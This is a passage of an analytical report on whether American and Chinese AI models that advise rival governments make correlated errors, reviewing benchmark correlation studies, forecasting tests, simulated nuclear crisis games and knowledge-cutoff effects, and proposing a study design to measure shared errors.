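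Here d is higher for easier questions, a measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, so the method could also account for wrong options that models were especially likely to choose. They then checked whether pairs of models still erred together more often than the models' abilities and the items' difficulties predicted.

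Under the assumption that every question was equally difficult, the models' errors looked strongly correlated, much as in the earlier studies. When difficulty could vary in the analysis, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Taken alone, this result suggests that the models err together mainly because some questions are hard.

But the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers, so it can mistake a shared error for a hard question. Suppose a class studied from a textbook with a mistake in it, and everyone missed question 12. A teacher who sees only this class's exams will conclude that the question was hard. To learn that it was easy and the textbook was wrong, the teacher would need to see exams from students who used a different textbook.

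Jo and colleagues showed that a method that adjusts for question difficulty can miss correlated errors when the language models being compared are all very similar. They first applied the method to OpenAI's models alone, which probably share much of their design and training data. The method classed the questions these models all missed as extremely hard, so the measured correlation among them fell to the level of noise. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added models from other developers, which disagreed with OpenAI's more often. A second test, with simple programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, gave the same pattern.

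This leaves two explanations for the HELM results. The models may be largely independent and merely struggle with the same hard questions, or they may be so alike that the questions look hard only because all the models share the same weaknesses. To tell which is right, researchers would need to test whether models built in a very different way miss the same questions, because more answers from the same kinds of models would not be enough.

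Jo and colleagues do find some monoculture in the Hugging Face collection, which is more varied. Its models fall into two clusters that match their developers, families and development pipelines better than their overall accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects. So lineage seems to matter, at least among the mostly open-weight models in this collection, the kind a state without its own AI developer would download.

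Goel and colleagues had also examined difficulty and concluded that it was not a significant confounder, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. This conflicts less than it seems to with the later paper by Jo and colleagues, which asked how much correlation exists, while Goel and colleagues were explaining why similarity increases with accuracy. Difficulty could explain much of the overall correlation without explaining that increase. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any set of answers look independent, so researchers cannot settle the dispute with statistics alone and have to decide what to count as ordinary difficulty.

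None of these studies concerns governments. If two rival governments' models both overestimate the same air force, both governments are misinformed, whether the error arose because the question was hard or because the models share an ancestor. The cause matters more when a government looks for a remedy. Switching to an unrelated model helps if the error came from shared ancestry, but not if the question is hard for every model. If it is just as hard for human analysts, the rivals might have made the same mistake without AI.

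Gaps in shared training data could cause different models to make the same errors. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse several simple classifiers that learn from one dataset. If the classifiers differ because of chance events during training, retraining can produce one that gets a case right, but it doesn't help if the dataset contains no example of that type of case. All the classifiers may then fail together. If a type of case makes up 1 in 10,000 examples, a random dataset of 10,000 examples has about a 37% chance of containing none, and one of 20,000 has about a 14% chance. Language models are far more complicated than these classifiers, but the same reasoning suggests that two developers who collect the same web pages will also miss the same things.

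### Errors that come from the test itself

Some of the measured similarity may be unrelated to the models' knowledge. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer on 6 of 198 difficult science questions and none of 530 mathematics questions. It counts only 4 of the 6 as true shared errors. In one of the six, all four models made the same assumption about an accelerating machine and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536, which is a real mistake in reasoning. In another, they all gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave the same quantity per gram, which is closer to a misunderstanding about units. An incorrect answer key would have a similar effect, since models that gave the right answer would appear to share an error.

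The multiple-choice format can also create agreement. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, compared 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the biggest common pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When he rotated the options, the pattern stayed with the letter, not the answer. Much of it came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it probably matters little for the best systems. The problem does not arise when a government asks for a written assessment.

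*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found shared errors using a stricter test, which accounts for each model's own tendencies in choosing wrong options. GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model both missed 15 of 46 science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 (67%), compared with the 31% the test predicted. Both models also gave their shared wrong answers consistently when asked repeatedly. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a second model's confident agreement does not confirm that an answer is correct.

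### Can anyone predict which models will fail together?

Tieman and Markou tried to predict shared failures without looking at the test answers. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts, collected 50 responses to each prompt from every model, and measured how the responses differed in meaning and structure. To compare structure, they used a file-compression program, which shortens text by finding repeated patterns. If two responses share many patterns, they take up little more space compressed together than one does alone. The researchers also scrambled each response and removed the differences they could predict from the scrambled versions. This left differences in how the models arranged their text, apart from which characters they used.

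Across ten sets of test questions, pairs of models that differed more in structure made fewer correlated errors. The partial correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after allowing for accuracy and differences in meaning. The relationship was negative on all ten tests, but the individual interval excluded zero on only four. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer correlated errors.

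A correlation of −0.216 is weak and leaves most of the variation between pairs unexplained. Still, the average chance-corrected score for shared wrong answers was nearly twice as high among the fifth of pairs with the most similar structure (0.167) as among the fifth with the least similar (0.086). Every pair faced the same questions, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why some pairs shared more wrong answers than others. Difficulty may still explain part of the 0.086 score among the least similar pairs, because the correction accounts for tempting wrong answers but not fully for hard questions.

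Two AI advisers to a government can word their answers differently, and even express different ideas, without being independent. The study did not test whether choosing models with different structures reduces shared errors. It also tested the models without the documents and tools they would have as AI advisers.

### Open-ended answers

Drafting options for a leader is more like open-ended writing than like a multiple-choice test. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 requests with no single correct answer, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They measured how similar the responses were using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used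 some of the same phrases, such as "with bold, eye-catching".

These percentages overstate how much the responses converge. Two responses to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they will score fairly high even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of responses to the same request that expressed clearly different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs still scored above 0.8, the threshold that the original paper had used as a sign of convergence.

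The effect remained in Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis, though they leave open whether the hivemind is real. Pairs in the original study passed the threshold two to three times as often as their pairs with different ideas. When they asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. People may also favor this metaphor, but nobody collected human answers for comparison.

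Similarity in writing is also not the same as shared error, because a metaphor can't be wrong. At most, similar writing suggests that if two rivals' staffs ask their models for options in a crisis, the models may give the same few familiar ones and omit the same unusual ones.

### American and Chinese models

Few studies compare the errors of American and Chinese models directly. Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 had a similarity of 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 with Alibaba's qwen-max, so on these requests the American model was almost as close to DeepSeek's as another Chinese model was. They say the causes are unclear, but suggest shared data or training on text written by other models.

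The most direct comparison of errors comes from forecasting. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) found that Claude's and Qwen's errors had a correlation of 0.32 for events before the knowledge cutoff and 0.53 for later events.

*CIBuzzBench* (2026) tested current models from both countries on Chinese internet slang, a subject on which Chinese developers might have an advantage. Puns based on similar sounds were among the hardest expressions for most models to recognise as harmful, whichever country the models came from. The published error rates cover whole categories rather than individual questions, so they show similar weaknesses but not whether the models made the same mistakes. When the task was to match an expression with its equivalent, asking in Chinese reduced the errors of Claude Opus 4.8 in nearly every category but had smaller or mixed effects on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

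*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) also found that a model's country of origin mattered little. It compared the values expressed by 20 American and Chinese models with those of people in both countries, and models from both countries were closer to the American participants. Shared values could lead two models to give similar advice, but they do not show that the models would get the same facts wrong.

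*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a low correlation between the errors of leading and open-weight models. This gives some reason to expect that the two governments' models share fewer errors, since the PLA mostly asks for open-weight models and the Pentagon's platform offers closed ones. But the study did not compare countries, and the correlation may rise as open-weight models become more accurate.

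On test questions, different models share wrong answers much more often than naive chance predicts, and researchers still dispute how much of this comes from the models and how much from the questions. Anyone estimating the risk for two governments should not assume that their models' errors are independent. But the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on HELM is how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. It is not the probability that both governments' models will be wrong in a crisis.

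## Do they make the same errors about geopolitics and crises?

A government in a crisis wants to predict what its rival will do and decide how to respond. Researchers have tested language models on both tasks, mostly in separate studies. Forecasting studies can identify errors because they compare predictions with real events. Studies of crisis decisions usually can't, because nobody knows the correct response to an invented crisis, but they can show whether different models favor similar responses.

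### Forecasts of real events

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. Every question had resolved as yes or no between 2019 and 2025. The models read each question and some background, then gave a probability that the answer was yes. Spiro calculated the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so a model that gave 30% to an event that happened had an error of 0.3 − 1 = −0.7.

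The correlation between the models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro cites earlier research in which the correlation for human forecasters was usually 0.1 to 0.3, and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". If the same were true of American and Chinese models, two rival governments consulting them would usually be misinformed at the same time.

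All three models also overestimated the probability of yes, on average by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. A yes usually means that something happens, so the models expected too many events. If two rival governments each ask whether the other will attack, and both models overstate the chance, each government could fear the other more than it should. This is an inference from Spiro's result, and the overestimate was fairly small on geopolitical questions, at about 7 points.

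### Why the correlation is misleading

Much of the average correlation of 0.77 (the maximum is 1) could come from the way Spiro calculated the errors. Any forecast below 100% has a negative error if the event happens, and any forecast above 0% has a positive error if it doesn't. Any two forecasters' errors will therefore tend to be correlated, even if the forecasters have nothing in common.

Suppose two forecasters pick probabilities at random, ignoring both the events and each other. If half the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. If each forecaster's probabilities have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, their variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The two sets of errors have only the outcomes in common, so

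correlation of errors = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) ≈ 0.74.

Two random forecasters would therefore come very close to Spiro's result. The comparison with people is also doubtful, because it is fair only if the human figures come from yes-or-no questions scored the same way.

This doesn't prove that the three models err independently. Random forecasters would make much larger errors than Spiro's models did, and better forecasts reduce the effect. Suppose two models gave events that happened probabilities averaging 40 points higher than those they gave events that didn't, but their forecasts were otherwise unrelated. If their errors were about as large as those Spiro measured, the correlation between those errors would be about 0.56. The difference between 0.56 and 0.77 would then be real similarity, but finding the true baseline would require the individual forecasts.

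The difference between two models' errors on a question equals the difference between their forecasts, because the outcome cancels out. Combining Spiro's published correlations with each model's average squared error therefore shows that any two of the models typically differed by 25 to 29 percentage points on the same question. Two governments using different models could easily get forecasts of 40% and 65% for the same event and make different decisions.

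Even so, averaging the three models' forecasts would have improved accuracy only a little. The Brier score, which measures average squared error, is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. Claude, the best of the three, scored 0.161. The averaged forecast would have scored about 0.150, calculated from the same published figures. The combined forecast of Metaculus users scored 0.084. The models disagreed more than the phrase "single oracle" suggests, but they also shared many mistakes that people avoided.

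A better measure would compare the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. Within each group the outcome is constant, so subtracting it can't create a correlation. Difficulty would still be a problem, as it is for the test results in the previous section, because two good forecasters would both have given a low probability to an event that surprised everyone. Researchers could use the combined human forecast to estimate how predictable each event was. They would then remove the part of each model's forecast that the outcome and the human forecast explain, and correlate what is left.

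### Did people already make these errors?

The leftover correlation would exclude any errors that the models share with people, and there may be many. Spiro sorted the questions into five topics and compared the models' average lean on each with that of human forecasters before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The two correlated at 0.87 across the topics. On geopolitics, both the models and the people were about 7 points too high. Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from human writing. If he is right, analysts in rival states may have shared some of these errors long before they had AI advisers.

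But the correlation is based on only five data points, one for each topic. Much of it comes from technology, where people and models both overestimated by 25 points and which had only 16 questions from before ChatGPT. Without technology, the correlation drops to about 0.55, calculated from Spiro's table. For questions that resolved after ChatGPT's launch, the correlation was −0.28, although the change was not statistically significant in his own test.

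Spiro also checked whether Metaculus users had started to copy the models. On 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, the human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but he found no clear influence after accounting for both moving towards the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. Metaculus users are practised forecasters who beat the models, so a hurried government staff might well defer to the models more.

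The study has other weaknesses. It is a preprint by one author, who used a single main prompt and no Chinese model. The three models are now old, and they could not search for evidence as a government's AI adviser probably would. They may also have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions that all three models got right with near certainty, but the average correlation without them was 0.78, almost the same as with them.

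### Newer forecasting data

A more recent study, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem with subtracting outcomes by comparing the models' forecasts directly. The researchers, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, used 113 yes-or-no Metaculus tournament questions that resolved between May and July 2025. According to the paper, every model's knowledge cutoff was before the tournament began. The researchers also gave the models evidence they had retrieved for each question.

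On this test, GPT-5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 both made forecasts close to those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4, which is American like Gemini, differed from it more, as did a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b that Mantic had trained on forecasting questions.

Aitchison and colleagues then looked for the best way to combine five forecasts. This depends on both accuracy and disagreement:

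squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

Averaging equally accurate forecasters works better when they disagree more. The best combination used two forecasts from Mantic's own model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and none from Kimi. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because other models could replace them.

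If these results carry over to the versions on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, an analyst who has consulted Gemini would gain more from asking Grok than from asking ChatGPT. A Chinese AI adviser built on Kimi might give much the same forecast as Gemini, though DeepSeek is the model named in most of the procurement notices.

Models that make similar forecasts do not necessarily make similar errors. The researchers also prepared the evidence in advance, so the models probably read the same material, whereas rival governments would give their models different files. The paper gives no margins of error for its rankings. Its sample questions asked whether Discord would announce plans to sell shares and whether Greenland would set a date for an independence referendum, which are very different from questions about a military crisis.

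Neither study reports the corrected correlation, but researchers could calculate it from Mantic's forecasts or from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasts on questions whose answers aren't yet known. The correlations between Claude's and Qwen's errors in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* need the same correction. Until someone makes these corrections, the forecasting evidence supports a real overlap between the errors of American and Chinese models, but doesn't give a reliable figure for it.

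### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced an intention. Both sides then chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and their choices could differ from what they had announced.

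Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts or demonstrations, in 95% of the games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and a random accident built into the game escalated it to all-out war.

The models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Payne suggests that training may make models able to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

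The game's rules could be a simpler explanation for at least part of this. On each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a side that made a concession would usually lose territory. To find out whether the models would ever compromise, someone would have to run the same crises under rules that sometimes reward compromise.

The models had very different styles. Claude escalated steadily and won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only two of six when there was one. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games without a deadline, but became much more aggressive and won six of eight with a deadline. Gemini was erratic throughout. Payne gave each side's leader a personality and described one as unpredictable, but each model played both roles and kept its style.

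Their mistakes about each other also differed. Payne scored actions on a scale of up to 1,000, for all-out nuclear war. On average, GPT-5.2's predictions were 43 points too mild and Gemini's were 55 points too severe, while Claude's were only about 6 points off. The models were predicting different opponents, so these figures don't isolate a bias in each one. Claude and Gemini did share one important error. In games with a deadline, both took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as evidence that it would hold back, and both lost games when it escalated near the end.

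The games between copies of one model come closest to the case of rivals consulting the same adviser. When Claude played Claude, the game reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. The Gemini game reached it on turn 1 and ended on turn 9. The GPT-5.2 game lasted the full 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Payne ran only one such game per model, and the scenarios varied, so the differences could have several causes. But the results give no reason to think a shared model always calms or always escalates a crisis.

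A model's style can also change from game to game. According to ChinaTalk's *$25k Contest*, the company Good Start Labs found that Claude often chose peace over victory in the board game Diplomacy. In Payne's games, by contrast, Claude repeatedly threatened nuclear strikes, though the rules were different and the model versions may have been too.

### Earlier simulations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier simulation with eight invented countries. In each run, one model controlled all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing their actions from a list of 27. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual post-training.

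None of the five models showed a statistically significant de-escalation in any scenario, even when the simulation began without a conflict. GPT-3.5 was among the most aggressive models, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the most cautious. Nuclear attacks made up about 7% of actions by the GPT-4 version without post-training and none of those by ordinary GPT-4. Post-training therefore seems to matter a great deal, so two countries could get very different advice from models built on similar base models.

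Rivera and colleagues had all eight countries use the same model in every run. They didn't run mixed groups for comparison, so their results can't show whether sharing a model made escalation more or less likely. They describe their work as a proof of concept and note that different prompts could have made the models more or less aggressive.

Rivera and colleagues suggest that models from different companies may all escalate because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. Panda and Reddie (2026) make a similar argument in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They add that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter enemies, while officials discuss their doubts in private. Training data includes the public statements but rarely the private discussions.

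If this is right, American and Chinese models could share the error, because developers in both countries can train on the same strategic writing. But it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved very differently even though they came from one company and presumably learned from much of the same writing. Nobody has tested the idea by changing the training texts.

### Advice to named countries

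The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the AI company Scale AI asked seven models for recommendations instead of having them play a game. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) inserted different countries into 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, which produced 66,473 questions.

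In one scenario, a state declares a border treaty unequal and therefore void. The disputed area contains important natural resources. The model must recommend either accepting the existing border or quickly sending troops into the area. The researchers asked this about China and Russia, Germany and France, the United States and Mexico, and other pairs. The format makes the models easy to compare but leaves out most of what a real adviser could suggest, such as mediation.

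Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. CSIS later added DeepSeek-V3, and its article *Hawkish AI?* reports that the model resembled the more escalatory group. The article presents this as a tendency DeepSeek shares with other Chinese models, and CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* also singles out Chinese models.

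A model's country didn't reliably predict its advice on escalation, because Gemini and the small Llama are American and were in the same group. Its family didn't either, because CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* puts the larger Llama 70B among the models that tended to reduce conflict.

All eight models did share one tendency, recommending more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. The same model could therefore give more aggressive advice to an American official than to a Chinese official if each named their own country. Jensen and colleagues stress that the scenarios have no objectively correct answers, so the results are evidence of a shared preference but not of a shared error.

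### Can a game predict what an adviser would say?

Panda and Reddie object that games between language models provide data about language models, not about the people who would decide in a real nuclear crisis. Officials have professional experience and their own attitudes to risk, and they can reject a model's recommendation. Their staff would also give a model different tasks. They might ask it to summarise a rival's statement or list ways to end a blockade, but they would seldom tell it to win a contest for territory. A model that never chose to concede in Payne's game might still list concessions if an official asked for them.

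This is a strong objection to treating the rates of nuclear use as forecasts. It is a weaker objection to using them to judge whether two advisers have similar tendencies, because that requires measuring the models' own behaviour. If every model tends to leave out a modest concession, two staffs may each have to think of it without help. Rivera and colleagues also warn that officials may come to rely on AI advice and carry it out with little thought. There would then be less difference between a model that advises and one that decides.

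The answer depends on whether the models' shared tendencies persist in realistic use, and there is little evidence that they do. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed drastically when Payne introduced a deadline. According to CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, careful instructions and further training could reduce the biases it reports. The simulations are therefore a good reason to test AI models that advise governments for shared tendencies, but weak evidence of what those models would recommend.

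### How to settle the question

No published study has measured how often current American and Chinese models make the same errors about geopolitics after adjusting for question difficulty. Such a study is feasible. It would include several leading models from each country, along with the open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models that Chinese military units request. Every model would answer every question in both English and Chinese, so researchers could separate the effects of model and language. CSIS's *AI Benchmarking and the Future of Foreign Policy* calls for tests of how models behave in different languages and cultural contexts.

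The questions should be about events that resolve after every model's knowledge cutoff, and the researchers should record the forecasts before the outcomes are known. For example, the questions could ask whether a country will hold a large exercise near a rival's coast within a month, or whether it will withdraw an ambassador. Half the prompts could ask whether an event will happen and half whether it will fail to happen. This would show whether a lean towards yes comes from the wording or from a tendency to expect events to happen.

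The test would also need to vary the documents the models read. In one version the models would receive no documents, in another they would all receive the same documents, and in a third the American and Chinese models would receive different ones, as rival governments' advisers would. If the errors were correlated only when the models read the same documents, the errors would come mainly from the evidence and not from the models.

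To control for difficulty, the researchers would collect forecasts from American and Chinese experts and remove the part of the models' forecasts that the outcome and the experts' combined forecast could explain. They would also measure how much the two groups of experts overlapped in their errors. If the models' errors overlapped no more than the experts' did, AI advisers would add little to a problem that rival governments already have.

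A hundred questions would be too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study with 113 questions would have a margin of error of about ±0.17, while one with 320 would have about ±0.10. These margins assume that the questions are independent, and they would be wider if, for example, twenty of the questions were about the same war. Researchers would need several hundred questions spread over many disputes, and most of the questions would still concern ordinary diplomacy because serious crises are rare.

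## What happens when a crisis is unlike anything in the training data?

A model's training data ends at its knowledge cutoff, but its knowledge usually becomes sparse before then. *Dated Data* (2024) uses "effective cutoff" for the date at which a model's knowledge of a source actually ends, and found that this often differs greatly from the date the developer reports. New copies of the web contain many old pages, and developers miss some duplicates, so old versions of a document can outnumber the current one. Recent events also have less coverage because people keep writing about an event for years. The data for a model trained at the start of 2025 therefore contains far more about 2022 than about December 2024.

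In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could reliably have answered in advance. They scored the answers from 0 to 2 and looked for dates when a model's scores dropped sharply. Claude Sonnet 4, whose stated cutoff is January 2025, averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. It declined to answer 95% of the questions about the last period, which at least warns the user. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% of questions about events after its drop in September 2023, and got most of the others wrong.

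Outdated training data can also affect an answer when the question doesn't mention a date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The model applied outdated American standards without expressing uncertainty, although the European Union had made that level its legal limit in February 2024. A model could make the same kind of mistake about a rival's missiles if the rival had recently replaced them.

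### Do rivals' blind periods overlap?

The table gives stated and measured dates for some American and Chinese models. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.2's date. The other dates come from Pęzik and colleagues, who tested the models in 2025. The developers have since released newer models.

| Model | Country | Stated cutoff | Measured drops in knowledge |
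|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | United States | August 2025 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | United States | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Grok 4 | United States | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Kimi K2 | China | July 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
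| GLM-4.5 | China | None | March 2024, January 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | China | None | July 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | None | July 2024 |

A model's training data doesn't cover events after its cutoff, and this gap remains until someone retrains or replaces the model. Any two models therefore both lack data on everything after the later of their two cutoffs, including a crisis that breaks out today. Suppose state A's model has a cutoff of January 2025, state B's has a cutoff of July 2024, and a crisis begins in January 2026. Both models lack data on the 12 months before the crisis, and only A's has data on the six months before that, which include the fall of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024.

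Models from the same country can have different gaps. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are both Chinese, but their last measured drops are six months apart. The measurements may also understate what Chinese models know, because all the questions came from British and American news outlets. A military that runs a downloaded open-weight model for years will have a longer gap than one that keeps buying the latest release. If the developer states no cutoff, the military's staff may not know how long the gap is.

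### Searching for current documents

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software searches for recent documents and adds passages from them to the model's prompt without changing its parameters. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes users repeatedly asking Grok about an AI-generated video of a damaged airport. At first, 31% of Grok's answers identified the video as footage of Tel Aviv's airport. The answers became more accurate after a correction appeared on the post and Grok began citing it.

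But search helps only when the software uses it. On the morning of 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its president. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes WIRED's account of the test, which used the free, default versions of the main chatbots. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied the invasion and suggested that reports of it came from misinformation. *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, by the cognitive scientist Marcus, reports that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

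WIRED blamed the knowledge cutoff, which for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT two days later, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so it is more likely that the software failed to start a search on the first morning. Perplexity's spokesperson gave WIRED a similar explanation, saying its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The correct answers from Claude and Google support this view because they suggest the news was already available when WIRED ran its test.

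Two governments that relied on these public chatbots could have received opposite accounts of the same event that morning. A government can prevent this failure fairly easily by making its system search every time and adding its own secret reports.

### Misreading new reports

A model can also have the right document and wrongly judge it to be fabricated. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked four models whether single news passages were fabricated. The models wrongly flagged 46% of the genuine passages, ranging from 20% for the Chinese GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5. When forecasting, models rarely questioned what they had retrieved. An analyst who asks "Is this report true?" may therefore get a much more sceptical answer than one who asks "What will happen next?"

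Xu and colleagues found more sensible caution. They gave 22 models claims about 737 news events from November 2025, with evidence that ended three days before the event, on the day, or three days after. The more capable models often labelled a claim "ambiguous" when the early evidence couldn't settle it. However, "ambiguous" was the right answer for 84% of the claims in the earliest set, so a model that always gave this answer would have looked very accurate. The result shows that models can recognise a lack of evidence when "ambiguous" is an option, but hurried staff may not offer that option.

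Models can also mistake a new event for an old one. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) reports that when users asked Grok about footage of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, it attributed the footage to a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. Grok also said that photographs of the victims' graves were from Jakarta, and at other times explained them differently. These are a public chatbot's errors in recognising images, so they are only indirect evidence about military analysis. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) describes a similar problem with text. When a retrieved document contradicts what a model has learned, often because the facts have changed, the model sometimes follows the document and sometimes relies on what it learned.

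### Five models and a new war

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence. It tested three American models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash) and two Chinese ones (Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-35B) on the first days of the Iran war, which began after all five models' training cutoffs. The study covered 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, and at each one the models received only news published before it. They were asked 42 questions in total whose answers could later be checked, along with some broader ones.

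The day before the war began with strikes on Iran, Li and colleagues asked five models how the confrontation with the United States would most probably end. All five wrongly expected a fairly quick and clean resolution and interpreted the American military build-up mainly as pressure for a deal. But when the researchers asked directly whether the United States would strike Iran, all five treated the danger as serious. Two governments consulting these models could have received reassurance or a warning, depending on how their staffs phrased the question.

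The models agreed less about particular decisions. GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave the talks in Geneva much more weight than Claude did. Gemini rated Britain as considerably more likely to join the war than Claude and GPT-5.4 did. Gemini also gave reasons why Iran might abandon the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Claude rated a formal withdrawal as unlikely. All three models are American, so states that buy models from the same country can still get different advice.

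The news articles also described the short war of June 2025, in which Iran had responded with restraint. Several models rejected this obvious precedent. Claude and Gemini both argued that Iran would be bolder this time because it had already survived one American attack. The broader war that followed fits this argument. But rejecting the precedent did not make the two models independent, because they replaced it with the same argument and would have failed together if that argument had been wrong.

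Li and colleagues scored each model as 1 minus the average gap between its probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% would score 0.5. The five models scored between 0.63 and 0.75. They did best on economic consequences, such as energy prices, with an average of 0.79. They did worst on questions about leaders' decisions and about other countries entering the war, averaging 0.67 on each, and these questions matter most to a government trying to predict a rival.

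These averages can hide large disagreements. Claude and Kimi both scored 0.73 overall. On 3 March, Claude scored 0.35 and Kimi 0.78 on three questions about the war's spread. Two days earlier, Claude scored 0.82 and Kimi 0.63 on three questions about Britain, NATO and Mediterranean shipping. Three questions are too few to show that either model is better at predicting how wars spread, but the two models made different mistakes despite their equal overall scores. As in Mantic's forecasting test, all the models read the same news, so rival governments' advisers would probably differ more.

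None of this evidence shows whether models rely on the same precedent for events beyond their cutoffs or extrapolate in different ways. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* found that Claude's and Qwen's errors were more strongly correlated for events after the cutoff, but surprising events can raise such a correlation even if the models share no reasoning. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to record which past events each model relies on and check whether models that choose the same precedent also make the same errors.

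### Events without precedent

Newer data can fill most gaps in a model's knowledge of recent events, such as Maduro's capture. That event also had a precedent, since US forces captured Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, in January 1990. There has never been a nuclear exchange, so no update can supply a record of one.

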